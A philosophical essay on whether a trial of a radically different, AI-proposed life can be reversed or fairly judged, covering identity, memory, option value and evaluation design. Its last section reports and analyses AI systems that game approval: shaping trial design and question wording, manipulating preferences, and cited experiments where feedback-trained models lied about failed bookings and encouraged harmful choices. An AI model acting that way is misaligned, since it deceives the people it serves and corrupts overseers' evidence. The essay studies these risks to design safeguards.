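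Tubig and Gilbert note that surgeons need a participant's consent to remove an implant, but a company can still stop supporting it. A participant who refuses the operation may then be left with a device that no longer works. Ana's organisers could put her in the same position if they stopped maintaining the sense, so they should decide before the trial whether they would support a participant who chose to keep it.

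### Whether going home ends someone

Gilbert thought that a new person emerged when Leggett and her device began to work together, and he and his colleagues concluded that the company ended that person's existence by removing the device. If they are right, Ana's return may end a person's existence rather than just change her.

Most people would say that Ana existed before the trial and will still exist afterwards. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) take this view of patients who receive brain stimulation in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a Dutch article on the ethics of the treatment. They distinguish numerical identity, which is being the same individual, from narrative identity, which includes a person's values, social roles and understanding of her own life. Brain stimulation can change a patient's narrative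 identity without changing her numerical identity, as divorce or widowhood can. They think the important ethical question is whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating.

The change could still be a serious loss to the trial self. In *The Subjectively Enduring Self* (2016), Paul argues that people ordinarily recognise their past and future selves by imagining the world through their eyes. After a big enough change, a person may be able to see an earlier or later self only from the outside, as she would see someone else. One of Paul's examples is a neural chip that adds an unknown new sense and removes taste. On day eighty-nine, Ana might be unable to imagine caring about the choir again, and a month later she might remember herself by the lake as if she had watched someone else in a film.

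Jeff McMahan's view of dementia suggests that this is a matter of degree. He thinks the special concern people have for their own futures should weaken as their psychological ties to those futures weaken. If Ana keeps her memories and some of what she learned, the trial self has a good deal to look forward to at home. Full restoration would erase her ninety days, which is closer to ending someone. But people who lose a night to alcohol don't usually think anybody died, and ninety days is a small part of a life of more than forty years. After ten years in the settlement, with a child there, the trial self would have far more to lose, and the agreement Ana signed would seem a much weaker reason to take it from her.

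This is much harder to say about a copy. If a copy of Ana tried the settlement while the original stayed at home, the copy would have no life to return to, because another woman would already be living it. Switching the copy off would leave nobody to continue her from day ninety onwards. Giving her memories to the original would preserve a record of her stay, but the original would carry on with her own plans and affections.

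The organisers can't rely on the copy's memory of agreeing to the trial, because the original Ana signed the agreement, and she expected to go on living whatever happened. By day ninety the copy is a person with her own friends and plans, and another person's signature can't settle whether she lives. Even if the copy herself had agreed on her first day, she should be free to change her mind. Nobody should make a copy for a trial unless they are prepared to support her for as long as she wants to live.

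### Three rules for day ninety

The organisers have to choose a rule for the return before anyone enters, and participants should know what it is.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic return | Everyone gives a verdict from her old life, and a craving can't keep anyone in the settlement | Doctors may have to operate on competent people who refuse, and anyone who has found a better life loses it for good |
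| Return only if the trial self chooses it | Nobody undergoes an operation she has refused | The people who love the life most never judge it from outside, and someone who has become addicted to it stays |
| Automatic return, with a later right to go back | Everyone judges from her old life, and nobody has to give up the new one permanently | The returned self may decline to go back only because she can't imagine what she has lost |

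The third rule is the best of these because it makes mistakes less harmful. If Ana is right about the settlement, waiting at home before going back delays her by three months. But if she stays and is wrong, she may lose her marriage and never find out she was wrong.

For the right to go back to be real, doctors must be able to restore the sense, the settlement must keep a place for her, and the organisers must set aside the money beforehand so that she doesn't depend on a company that could fail as NeuroVista did. Her husband, however, would not be obliged to wait for her a second time.

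The trial self could still object that the doctors will be asking someone who can no longer experience the sense she is deciding about. The doctors could let the trial self record her reasons for the returned self to hear before choosing. They could also restore the sense for an hour, but if it does act like a drug, an hour might be enough to bring back the craving. It would be safer to try this only after other tests had found no sign of addiction.

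The third rule doesn't remove the problem of operating on someone who refuses. Engineers might avoid it by designing a sense that fades on day ninety unless doctors renew it. Ana would have agreed to this before she left, and nobody would have to touch her to end it. Refusing to renew it would still put pressure on her, but seems much less bad than forcing surgery on her.

If the sense can't fade by itself, the doctors should give Ana time to reconsider and then, if she is still competent and still refuses, leave it in place. They should record her verdict as missing, since she hasn't judged the settlement from home, and report how many other participants also refused.

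## Whether a trial can be fully reversed

Suppose Ana goes home willingly, and her doctors not only remove the electric sense but also restore every cell in her brain to its state on the morning she left. When her sister asks the next day whether life in the settlement is better, Ana can't say, because she no longer remembers living there. She believes her ninety days are about to begin.

### Why an informative trial leaves a trace

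Ana has had full restoration, and the trial has taught her nothing. The general argument has three steps:

1. A trial teaches the participant something only if it leaves a trace in her.
2. A trace is a change.
3. So a trial that teaches her something does not return her to exactly her earlier state.

Information theory makes this more precise. Let *E* be the life she sampled, including how good it was for her, *S* her state after the return, *R* any record kept outside her, and *V* her verdict. After the return, Ana has only her own mind and the record to go on, so *E* can affect *V* only through *S* and *R*. It follows that

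*I*(*E*; *V*) ≤ *I*(*E*; *S*, *R*).

Here *I*(*E*; *V*) is how much, in bits, someone learns about the life by hearing the verdict. It can't be more than they could learn by examining Ana's state and the record together. If her doctors restore the same *S* whatever the settlement was like, and *R* is empty, the right-hand side is zero, so her verdict carries no information about the life. Ana may still guess that she would like the settlement because she has always liked company, but she could have made that guess before she left.

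For example, suppose the settlement is equally likely to be better or worse for her than home, which is one bit of uncertainty. If what she remembers is correct about which is better 90% of the time, her state carries about 0.53 bits of information on the question. If she also misjudges her memory one time in ten, her verdict is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. Judging more carefully could raise that figure, but without a record it could never exceed 0.53 bits.

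The argument doesn't show that the trace has to be large. One bit is enough to record whether the settlement was better, and Ana could remember that much while staying the same in every way her husband would notice.

A large change may also reveal nothing about what happened during a trial. *Exploratory study of the long-term footprint of deep brain stimulation* examined animals with electrodes implanted in their brains, a month after stimulation had stopped. At one of the two sites tested, animals that had received stimulation and animals that had only had the electrodes showed a common pattern of change. An observer could tell from that pattern that an animal had electrodes, but not whether anyone had switched them on. Similarly, a scar on Ana's neck would show that she had an operation, but nothing about life in the settlement.

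A trial can also leave traces other than memories. *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* describes people with damage to the hippocampus who watched sad film clips and stayed sad after forgetting them. Five to ten minutes after the clips, they remembered few details, if any, but the feeling lasted for 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*. If Ana's doctors erased only her memories, she might come home unusually cheerful. Her mood would be weak evidence about the settlement, but she wouldn't know that and might attribute it to something unrelated, such as the weather.

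### A record kept while memory is erased

One way round the argument is to restore Ana completely but keep a record. She could write in a notebook during the trial and read it after her doctors erased her memory of the place. She would be back in her original state, but *R* would no longer be empty.

She would then be relying on the word of someone she does not remember being. Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, describes a detective who concludes from clues that Professor Plum committed a murder. By the time he tells the chief of police that it was Plum, he no longer remembers the clues. Barnett thinks the detective's belief still rests on them, so it is justified if the clues were good. The chief, who doesn't know the clues, needs reasons to trust the detective. Years later the detective has forgotten his conclusion too, and when he finds "it was Plum" in his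 old diary, he needs reasons to trust what he wrote, just as the chief needed reasons to trust him.

On this view, it matters whether Ana remembers her conclusion or reads it. If she remembers that the settlement was better, her belief still rests on what she experienced there, even if she can't recall the experience. If she reads it in the notebook, she needs evidence that the writer was a good judge. Barnett acknowledges that most philosophers who have compared memory with testimony consider them much more alike.

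The fact that Ana wrote the notebook herself is not enough reason to believe it. Barnett imagines hearing one claim from Sherlock and another from Clouseau, when you have no reason to think either man more reliable. He argues that you are equally justified in believing both, although only Sherlock deserves your trust. Ana can't tell whether she was a reliable writer from how confidently she wrote, so she would need the results of any tests her doctors gave her in the settlement. Any reasons she had written down would also help, except those that depended on how the sense felt.

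Once Ana reads the notebook, what she learns changes her, so she is no longer fully restored. She could instead give it to her sister unread. The trial would then inform somebody and still return Ana to her earlier state, so the three-step argument applies only to what the participant herself learns. But her sister would be reading the opinion that Ana's trial self wrote down before going home. The organisers brought Ana back to get her judgment from her old life, and they would have given that up.

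### Memory without the new values

The other way to avoid the argument is to restore Ana's values but let her keep her memories. Her verdict can then be informative, because she judges what she remembers by her old standards. But remembering the settlement may change those standards again.

Some memories of a trial wouldn't change a person's values. If Ana remembers that people in the settlement looked after lonely neighbours, she has only learned a new fact, which she can judge by her old values.

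But she may also remember how close she felt to her friends on the silent evenings, and within a week the choir may start to seem unsatisfying, much as earthly pleasures did to Berkeley's angel. Her doctors could reset her values, but the memory might change them again by the following week. They could instead numb her to the memory, so that she recalled the evenings as if they had happened to somebody else. She would then judge the settlement without much of what she had learned there.

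*Opting*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit's mid-1980s essay on big decisions, helps explain the difference. Someone who learns one new thing can in principle work out how her other beliefs should change, and the structure of her outlook survives. A big decision can change how she assigns value. Ullmann-Margalit likens this to a gestalt switch, in which the same picture suddenly looks like something else. Ana can learn that her neighbours were kind and keep her old values, but she may lose those values if a memory makes everything at home look different.

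Her doctors could test her values on the day she gets home and again three months later. If her values shift towards the settlement's in that time, and the values of participants whose memories were blocked do not, her memories are the likely cause.

### What doctors can't undo

Even if nobody in the settlement had influenced Ana's values, her brain might take time to recover. Siegel, Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain*, scanned healthy adults about eighteen times each, before, during and after a high dose of psilocybin. They measured functional connectivity, or how closely activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. Under the drug, connectivity changed three and a half times as much as it normally does from day to day, which is about as much as it differs between two people. Activity across the brain also became less synchronized.

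The effects did not all last equally long:

- Brain activity was back in step by the next scanning session.
- Connectivity across the whole brain had mostly returned to normal when the researchers measured it over the following three weeks.
- The connection between the front of the hippocampus and the default mode network, a group of regions linked to people's sense of self, stayed weaker for about three weeks.
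- That connection was back to its earlier strength six to twelve months later.

The last result comes from only four people, too few to reveal a small lasting change. The analysis of the earlier effects included six. Everyone in the study had taken a psychedelic at least once before, so the baseline scans could already have shown effects of an earlier dose.

*Emotions and brain function are altered up to one month* reports that 29 of the more than 35,000 connections examined were stronger a month after a single high dose. Only seven of them had also been stronger after a week, so it is hard to tell how many were lasting effects of the drug.

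Doctors can also miss a lasting change if they test only what someone can do. In *Experience leaves a lasting structural trace in cortical circuits*, Hofer, Mrsic-Flogel and colleagues closed one eye of adult mice for eight days. The part of the brain that handles input from both eyes began to respond more strongly to the open one. Some of its nerve cells also gained about 8% more spines, the tiny bumps on which they receive signals. When the researchers reopened the eye, the responses returned fully to normal, but many of the new spines were still there two weeks later. When they closed the same eye again, the responses shifted faster than before, without another increase in spines. Ana might likewise pass every test of her senses after her return, while her brain kept a change that would help her adapt faster on a second visit.

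A longer trial may also be harder to reverse. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, discusses whether doctors should describe deep brain stimulation as reversible. Some patients who had received it for more than four and a half years kept part of the benefit after doctors switched it off, whereas an earlier study found no lasting benefit after six months of treatment. Inserting the electrodes can also damage a little brain tissue, even if the stimulation is later stopped.

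Pugh distinguishes a merely temporary change from one that people can control, which he calls reversible in a "full-blooded" sense. A cold is temporary, but nobody can choose when it ends. Ana's doctors can choose when to remove the electric sense, but if her brain then needs three weeks to settle, she can only wait.

Even if Ana's doctors restored her perfectly, they could not give her back the ninety days or reverse how other people changed while she was away. She has missed a concert, and her pupils have got used to another teacher. Her husband may have found that he likes having the house to himself, and some parents at the school may wonder whether she will leave again.

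Ana might also find it harder to enjoy her friends' company. In the experiments reported in *The Unforeseen Costs of Extraordinary Experience*, people enjoyed having a better experience than their peers, as they had expected. But it also spoiled their later conversations and left them feeling worse than an ordinary experience would have, which they had not foreseen. Ana's friends may struggle to follow what she says about the settlement, and they may tire of hearing about it.

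Part of the change began before Ana left. Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" for a decision that a person knows will transform her and that she can't take back. She thinks the life a person rejects in such a decision keeps a "shadow presence", and that the person may measure her actual life against it, even if she turned down the new life and carried on as before. Once Ana knew about the AI's offer, she had an alternative to compare with her life at home. To undo that, her doctors would have to erase her memory of the offer as well as the trial, and persuade her sister never to mention it.

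### Goods that a short trial cannot sample

Ninety days may also be too short to include some of the best things about the settlement. Suppose Ana quarrels with a neighbour on day eighty. If she stayed for ten years, the quarrel might lead to her closest friendship there, but the trial would end before that friendship could develop.

In *Well-Being and Time*, J. David Velleman argues that the value of a life is not the sum of how well it goes at each moment. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in contentment with one that begins happily and ends in misery. Even if the good and bad moments in the two lives match exactly, most people would think the improving life better. Velleman thinks this is because later events change the meaning of earlier ones. For example, ten troubled years of marriage may lead to happiness with the same person, or to a divorce and an equally happy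 second marriage. The person could be just as well off from day to day in both cases, but in the first the bad years helped build the later happiness, while in the second she may regard them as wasted.

Someone who thinks well-being adds up could reply that people who prefer the improving life tacitly assume that adults feel joy and misery more deeply than children do. Velleman doubts that this explains the preference. He also points out that if well-being added up, fifteen happy years of childhood would limit how badly the whole life could turn out, and he thinks nobody reads the opening chapters of a biography that way.

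If the value of a life is the sum of its moments, ninety ordinary days could be a fair sample of a longer stay, once the novelty had worn off. But if Velleman is right, Ana could know exactly how good each day was and still not know how good it would be to live there for thirty years. She could describe the food, the work and the evenings, but not what it is like to have raised a child there or to have had neighbours rely on her for decades.

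Velleman's view also makes it harder to say that a trial has been undone. Pugh notes that a patient who has had a treatment will always have had it, but he sets this aside as trivial when assessing the treatment's future effects. It matters more in the story of a life, because later events can change what the trial meant to Ana even if her brain has been restored. If she later moves to the settlement, the ninety days will have been the beginning of her life there. If she never goes back, they may come to seem like an adventure, or like the time she nearly lost her husband.

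### Knowing that one can leave

Ullmann-Margalit suggests a strategy much like a trial, in which someone facing a big decision tries to break it into smaller, reversible steps. A woman unsure about marrying a man might live with him first, to get some sense of what her life would be like as his wife and who she would become. An academic offered a post in an unfamiliar country might teach there for a term, then bring the family for a year, and only then decide. Ullmann-Margalit thinks this strategy is reasonable where it can be used, but it isn't always possible.

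Living together doesn't let a couple try every part of marriage, though. Some people value marriage partly because neither spouse is still deciding whether to stay, and a couple can't experience that while they are still deciding.

Being able to leave can also affect how much people like what they have. Psychologists let some photography students change their minds about which of their prints to keep, and held others to their choice. Students had predicted that this would make no difference, but those who could change their minds liked their prints less. If the same is true of Ana, she may judge the settlement more harshly than a permanent resident would, and judge her home more kindly because she had never thought of leaving it until the AI's offer.

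Knowing they can leave could also make the settlement seem better to people than it is. Ana might laugh at a leaking roof she has to put up with for only another month, while a permanent resident would be furious. To find out which effect is stronger, the organisers could ask some volunteers to commit to a full year and compare their ratings at ninety days with those of people about to leave. However, anyone who stays for a year gives up more at home, and her doctors may have more to undo.

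Many small steps can also add up to a large one. Ullmann-Margalit calls it "drifting" when people make one minor decision after another without noticing that together these determine the course of their lives. Ana might move to the settlement permanently without ever deciding to, if she kept extending her stay a month at a time until her husband had stopped waiting and the school had hired someone else.

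Ji (2026) warns in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that an AI can make this kind of drift feel like a real choice. By ranking paths and giving advice, it can make one future look more certain and more freely chosen than it is. Ana and the organisers should therefore agree before she leaves on how many times the trial can be extended, perhaps only once. After that she would have to come home, or at least decide openly whether to give up her old life.

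### When a partial return is worth the risk

Pugh agrees with critics that deep brain stimulation isn't wholly reversible, but argues that they still have to show that the lasting effects are serious. A small scar and an amputated leg are both permanent, but the scar is far less serious. Because doctors can reverse the other effects, a patient can find out what a transformed state is like without committing to it permanently. Ana could get the same advantage from a trial, even if it left her with memories of it and a few awkward conversations.

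Option value is economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 40% chance that the settlement would be 50 points better for her than home over the rest of her life, and a 60% chance that it would be 50 points worse. The trial itself subtracts 5 points for lost time, strain on her marriage and whatever her doctors can't undo. Staying at home without a trial counts as zero.

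| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Move permanently without a trial | (0.4 × 50) − (0.6 × 50) | −10 |
| Trial, with a verdict that is always right | (0.4 × 50) − 5 | 15 |
| Trial, with a verdict that is right 80% of the time | (0.32 × 50) − (0.12 × 50) − 5 | 5 |
| Trial with full restoration and no record | 0 − 2 | −2 |

In the third row, Ana moves to the settlement if she judges it better after the trial, and otherwise stays at home. She has a 32% chance of moving and being right (0.4 × 0.8), and a 12% chance of moving and being wrong (0.6 × 0.2). Moving permanently without a trial would be a bad bet, but a trial is a good one even though her judgement may be wrong, because she can go home if she dislikes the life.

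The last row shows the result if full restoration removes most of the lasting effects and so reduces the loss from 5 points to 2. But Ana has then learned nothing, so she stays at home, as she would have done without the trial, and loses 2 points for no benefit. In this example, she should prefer the return that undoes less.

The result depends on invented numbers and assumes that both lives can be measured on one scale. If Ana's verdict were right only 70% of the time, the trial would be worth nothing to her. Her home life matters just as much. Suppose that her verdict is right 80% of the time, but there is a 10% risk that the trial will end her marriage, a loss of another 60 points. The expected loss from the trial rises from 5 points to 11, and its value falls from 5 to −1. The organisers might help Ana more by paying for her husband to visit than by perfecting the operation that removes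 the sense.

These sums leave out what other people learn. Ana's report could help thousands of others decide about the settlement, so the trial might be worth running even if the risk wasn't worth it for her. She would be taking that risk mainly for their benefit, and the organisers should tell her so before she agrees. They should also plan what to do if the trial goes badly. Ji argues that when an AI-guided path fails, people are owed some repair for the alternatives it closed off. For Ana, that could mean holding her teaching job open and paying her for the time she lost, though neither would bring back her marriage.

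## When the AI that proposes the life also designs the trial

Whether a trial is worth running depends on how often Ana's verdict is right, and whoever plans her ninety days can affect that. If the AI plans the trial and is aiming for favourable verdicts, it may be able to get them without offering anyone a better life. The organisers may still be tempted to give it the job, because it knows the settlement best.

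### What a designer can choose

Suppose newcomers usually love the settlement for about three months and then start to find it dull. An AI that has predicted this can propose a ninety-day trial. It can arrange a spectacular night on the lake in week six and a farewell feast on day eighty-nine, since people tend to judge an experience by its peak and its end. It can house Ana between two neighbours who like to sing, and house the most quarrelsome man in the village on the far shore. None of this involves lying to her, and a thoughtful host would do some of it anyway.

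The AI could also write the questions used to judge the trial. In *Uncomfortable Decisions*, Bloom and Paul (2022) imagine someone who could become either a dentist or a pianist. She would rate her happiness at +4 as a dentist and +2 as a pianist, but as a pianist she would say that a life devoted to music was much more satisfying. A designer could favor either career by choosing whether to ask her about happiness or satisfaction.

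Even small changes in wording can matter. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering a question. For example, people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. Similarly, Ana might say that she would miss the silent evenings and also that she wouldn't give up the choir for them, but the AI could ask only whether she would miss them.

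The AI's most important choice may be which life to propose. Suppose it considers a thousand ways of living. Ten are better for people than their present lives, and 90% of participants would approve of each. Five others are no better than their present lives but so soothing that 95% would approve of each. An AI that maximised approval would propose one of those five. The organisers could then run a fair trial and still get a misleading result.

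### Systems that learn to please

An AI might do all this without wishing to harm Ana, because its training rewarded approval. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI systems on human feedback, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises his argument that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Ana's verdict is also a score, so the AI may have learned to put a good verdict ahead of her interests.

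In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this kind of behaviour on a small scale by training a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task the model tried to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

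In another task, simulated therapy clients wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some of them rewarded the model for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of clients did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. The model's private reasoning also came to justify whatever had earned good ratings. An AI trained this way might therefore give the organisers a plausible reason for every feature of Ana's trial.

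The researchers made some of their simulated users very easy to sway, so we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary training has this effect. It does show that a model can learn to manipulate people without being asked to.

### What one favourable verdict is worth

Ana's sister began with a 20% chance that the settlement was better, and expected a better life to win approval 90% of the time. If *q* is the chance that a life which is no better wins approval anyway, then after a favourable verdict she should put the probability that the settlement is better at

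(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *q*).

Her earlier estimate took *q* to be 30%, but a trial designed to please could have a much higher *q*:

| Chance that a life no better wins approval | Probability that the settlement is better, if Ana approves | The same, if Ana disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 85% | 21% | 14% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

At 85%, Ana's approval shifts her sister's estimate by only one percentage point. Her sister would also learn less from Ana's disapproval than in an ordinary trial, because nearly everyone now approves whether or not the life is better, and the few who don't may just have been ill or homesick.

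Her sister probably won't know which kind of trial it was. If she thinks *q* is equally likely to be 30% or 85%, she should use the average, 57.5%, and Ana's approval takes her to 28%. She has reason to discount the verdict even if she never catches the AI manipulating anyone, because it had the opportunity and might have used it.

### Why ten participants are not ten independent witnesses

The organisers could send more people. If ten participants went through trials that Ana's sister knew to be honest, and all ten approved, each approval would triple the odds that the settlement was better. She would end up more than 99.9% sure that it was.

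But if one AI designed all ten trials, the participants had the same feast and answered the same questions. If the design made Ana approve of a life that was no better, it probably did the same to the other nine. Her sister's uncertainty about the designer applies to all ten verdicts, so she can't treat them as independent evidence.

The table shows what she should believe after ten approvals out of ten. In the middle three rows, she gives each designer a 50% chance of having built its trials to please, and *q* is 85% if it did and 30% if it didn't.

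| Who designed the ten trials | Probability that the settlement is better |
|---|---|
| Designers she knows to be honest | over 99.9% |
| Ten unconnected designers, one trial each | 96% |
| Two unconnected designers, five trials each | 64% |
| One designer | 47% |
| A designer she knows built them to please | 31% |

In the row with one designer, the chance that all ten approve is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if the settlement is better. If it isn't, the chance is 0.3¹⁰, or practically zero, in an honest trial and 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, in a trial built to please. Those two average about 10%. Ten approvals are therefore roughly three and a half times as likely if the settlement is better, which raises the odds from 1:4 to a little under even. Ten approvals from one designer's trials are only slightly stronger evidence than a single approval from an honest trial.

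Recruiting many more people may not help. Suppose a trial built to please would win 90% approval whatever the life was like. If one designer ran the trial for a thousand people and 900 approved, Ana's sister could rule out an honest trial of a life that was no better. She still couldn't tell whether people approved because the life was better or because the trial was built to please them, so the probability would stop at one in three.

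The trial's designer also has to be truly independent of the AI that proposed the life. Two copies of one model would probably make the same choices, and so might models from different companies if they were trained on similar human ratings. A human committee that asked the AI for ideas would be less independent than it looked.

### How people respond to an AI's advice

Nobody has tried a whole life that an AI designed, but many people already ask AI systems how to live. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that 68% of the 15- to 22-year-olds in a Gallup study had asked an AI for advice. Gallup interviewed 15,925 people in 16 countries. In 14 of those countries, it interviewed people online without selecting them at random, so the true share could be somewhat different.

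In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most were randomly assigned to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. They were not much more cautious when more was at stake, and over 60% followed even high-stakes advice.

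The advice did not improve their well-being compared with the control group. Just after the conversation they felt slightly worse than people who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

Without a control group, the study could easily have reached a more favourable conclusion about the advice. People who followed the advice rated how much it had helped them about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who didn't. But in the control group, people who followed a suggestion about a hobby also gave higher ratings than those who didn't, by almost exactly the same amount. Perhaps people who follow advice are readier to change, or more inclined to report that things went well. If the AI brought the organisers a hundred satisfied participants and no comparison group, they could not rule out explanations like these.

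Other trials have found benefits. Schoene, Lyubomirsky and colleagues (2026), in *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning In Life*, tested four chatbots that led people through exercises on gratitude, savouring and similar themes. Among 2,936 participants, all four improved mood, life satisfaction and sense of meaning compared with a neutral control. The conference programme lists the presentation as withdrawn, so the result deserves some caution, but it is plausible that a well-designed conversation can help.

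What people like can also differ from what is good for them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people who used either a sycophantic AI, which agreed with and supported their views, or a neutral one, which presented several perspectives. Those with the sycophantic AI felt better and more understood after their conversations. But they did not come to feel more understood by other people, and they were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70). The difference is small, and they spent as much time with others as before.

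In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI in random order and without labels. This was a very small version of Mill's test, because everyone who judged had tried all the options. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI as the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three turns, which was too short for anyone to notice an effect on their friendships.

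Ratings from ordinary use have the same weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that it might distort what people believed, valued or did. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, which concerned beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. However, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a higher share of approving ratings than usual. In about fifty cases, people seemed to have adopted false beliefs that the assistant had confirmed, such as conspiracy theories, and to have acted on them. Most kept believing them and expressed no regret. By contrast, people who had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI wrote often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Ana is more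 likely to notice that she has acted out of character than that she is wrong about the settlement.

Spending ninety days around the AI could also make her trust it more, regardless of how good its advice is. In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues' *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model every day for five days. Repeated use changed how close they felt to the model, and how competent and useful they thought it was, more than how much it knew about them did.

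This influence has limits. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed how much they decided to give. An AI that people like does not necessarily control their choices, but if it is scored on their verdict on a trial, it could score well just by being likeable.

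### When an AI can change the preferences it serves

The heroin example and Pettigrew's adoption case have shown how a change can make a person approve of it. An AI that can predict such changes has a further reason to cause them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out when an AI has this reason.

In the usual mathematical models, a person has one fixed reward function, which scores everything the AI does. Carroll and colleagues let the scores depend on her cognitive state, *θ*, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change *θ*. If *R*(*x*ₜ, *θ*) is the score that a person in state *θ* gives to what happens at step *t*, an AI working over *n* steps could try to maximise any of these totals:

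| Objective | Total | Preferences that count |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *R*(*x*ₜ, *θ*ₜ) | Those she has at each step |
| Final reward | Σ *R*(*x*ₜ, *θ*ₙ) | Those she has at the end |
| Initial reward | Σ *R*(*x*ₜ, *θ*₀) | Those she had at the start |

Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He scores the first exposure at −100 and every later one at +100. An AI that maximises real-time reward will convert him if it has at least three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the zero it would get by leaving him alone. An AI that maximises final reward will convert him even with only one step, because the converted Bob looks back and approves.

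Asking Ana for her verdict on day eighty-nine would use the objective called final reward. Carroll and colleagues think this objective gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people, since it ignores what they wanted before. Asking her after she has gone home is better, because the AI gains nothing from changes that the doctors undo. But it then has an incentive to cause changes that last after her return, such as dissatisfaction with the choir.

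Using only her original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. An AI that maximised initial reward would have kept Bob a conspiracy theorist if it had met him after he became one. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The AI turns him into one and he hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the young Derek would have wanted it to. If Ana's doctors judged the settlement only by what she wrote before she left, they could make the same mistake.

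Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, all of which either permit influence that people may not want or make the AI so cautious that it often does nothing. The most cautious one requires "unambiguous desirability": the person must do at least as well as she would have without the AI, by the standards of every cognitive state she could reach. For Ana this is stricter than requiring a favourable verdict from each of her three selves, because it also counts selves she could have become but never did. If some possible Ana would hate the settlement, the AI can't propose it. Yet the rule would still allow parenthood for Pettigrew's would-be parent, who prefers it at every stage even though it leaves him with a life he hardly values.

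Kanwal and Tran respond that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever their designers intend, so that influence should be governed. They want changes in what people value to rest on accurate beliefs, to win people's approval on reflection, and to stay within limits that protect them from manipulation. These aims are sensible, but the organisers are already seeking Ana's approval on reflection, and an AI that can shape her values may be able to shape her reflection too. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system gradually working its own objectives into what users want. If this happened to Ana, her verdict might be sincere and still express the AI's objective.

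### Safeguards

An obvious precaution is to have an independent team set the trial's length, draw Ana's neighbours by lot and write the questions. This would probably lower *q*, but the team would know the settlement less well than the AI does and might present it badly. Suppose that in the team's trial people approved a better life only 50% of the time, and a life that was no better 30% of the time. Ana's approval would then raise her sister's estimate from 20% to 29%, compared with 43% after a good honest trial and 21% after one designed to please. An independent team also can't help if the AI chose the settlement from a thousand possible lives because people would like it.

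The organisers can find out how much approval comes from the trial itself by running a second trial alongside it. This comparison group would try a different life that was just as new to them but that nobody claimed was better, such as living in a village where everyone learns to talk by whistling. The rest of their trial would match Ana's, and their approval rate would be an estimate of *q*. The sham implant described earlier would test something else, whether the electric sense matters. The AI should have no part in planning the comparison group's stay, since it could make the settlement look better by making the whistling village dull. The village might also turn out to be a good place to live, which would make the estimate too high.

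If both groups mostly approve, the organisers will need many participants to detect a difference between them. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 85% approval requires nearly 700 people in each group, while a dozen or so in each would be enough if the figures were 90% and 30%. A trial designed to please therefore needs far more participants to reveal a difference, even when the comparison is fair.

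Fixing the criteria in advance prevents the AI from waiting for the results and then emphasising whichever question came out well. For instance, Ana and the organisers could agree to count the trial as a success only if she still prefers the settlement six months after her return and her old abilities are intact. But an AI that knows the criteria can aim at them, just as a teacher can prepare pupils for an exam without teaching them the subject, so the organisers could keep some of their measures secret from it. They should also let Ana mention benefits that nobody had thought to list, and treat these as a reason for another trial rather than as a success in this one.

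Varying the order in which people try several lives controls only for the effects of order. The 500 people who compared chatbots tried them in random order, and most still preferred the flattering one, with no detectable effect of order on their choice. If the AI designed all the lives on offer, it could make its favourite the most pleasing, whatever the order.

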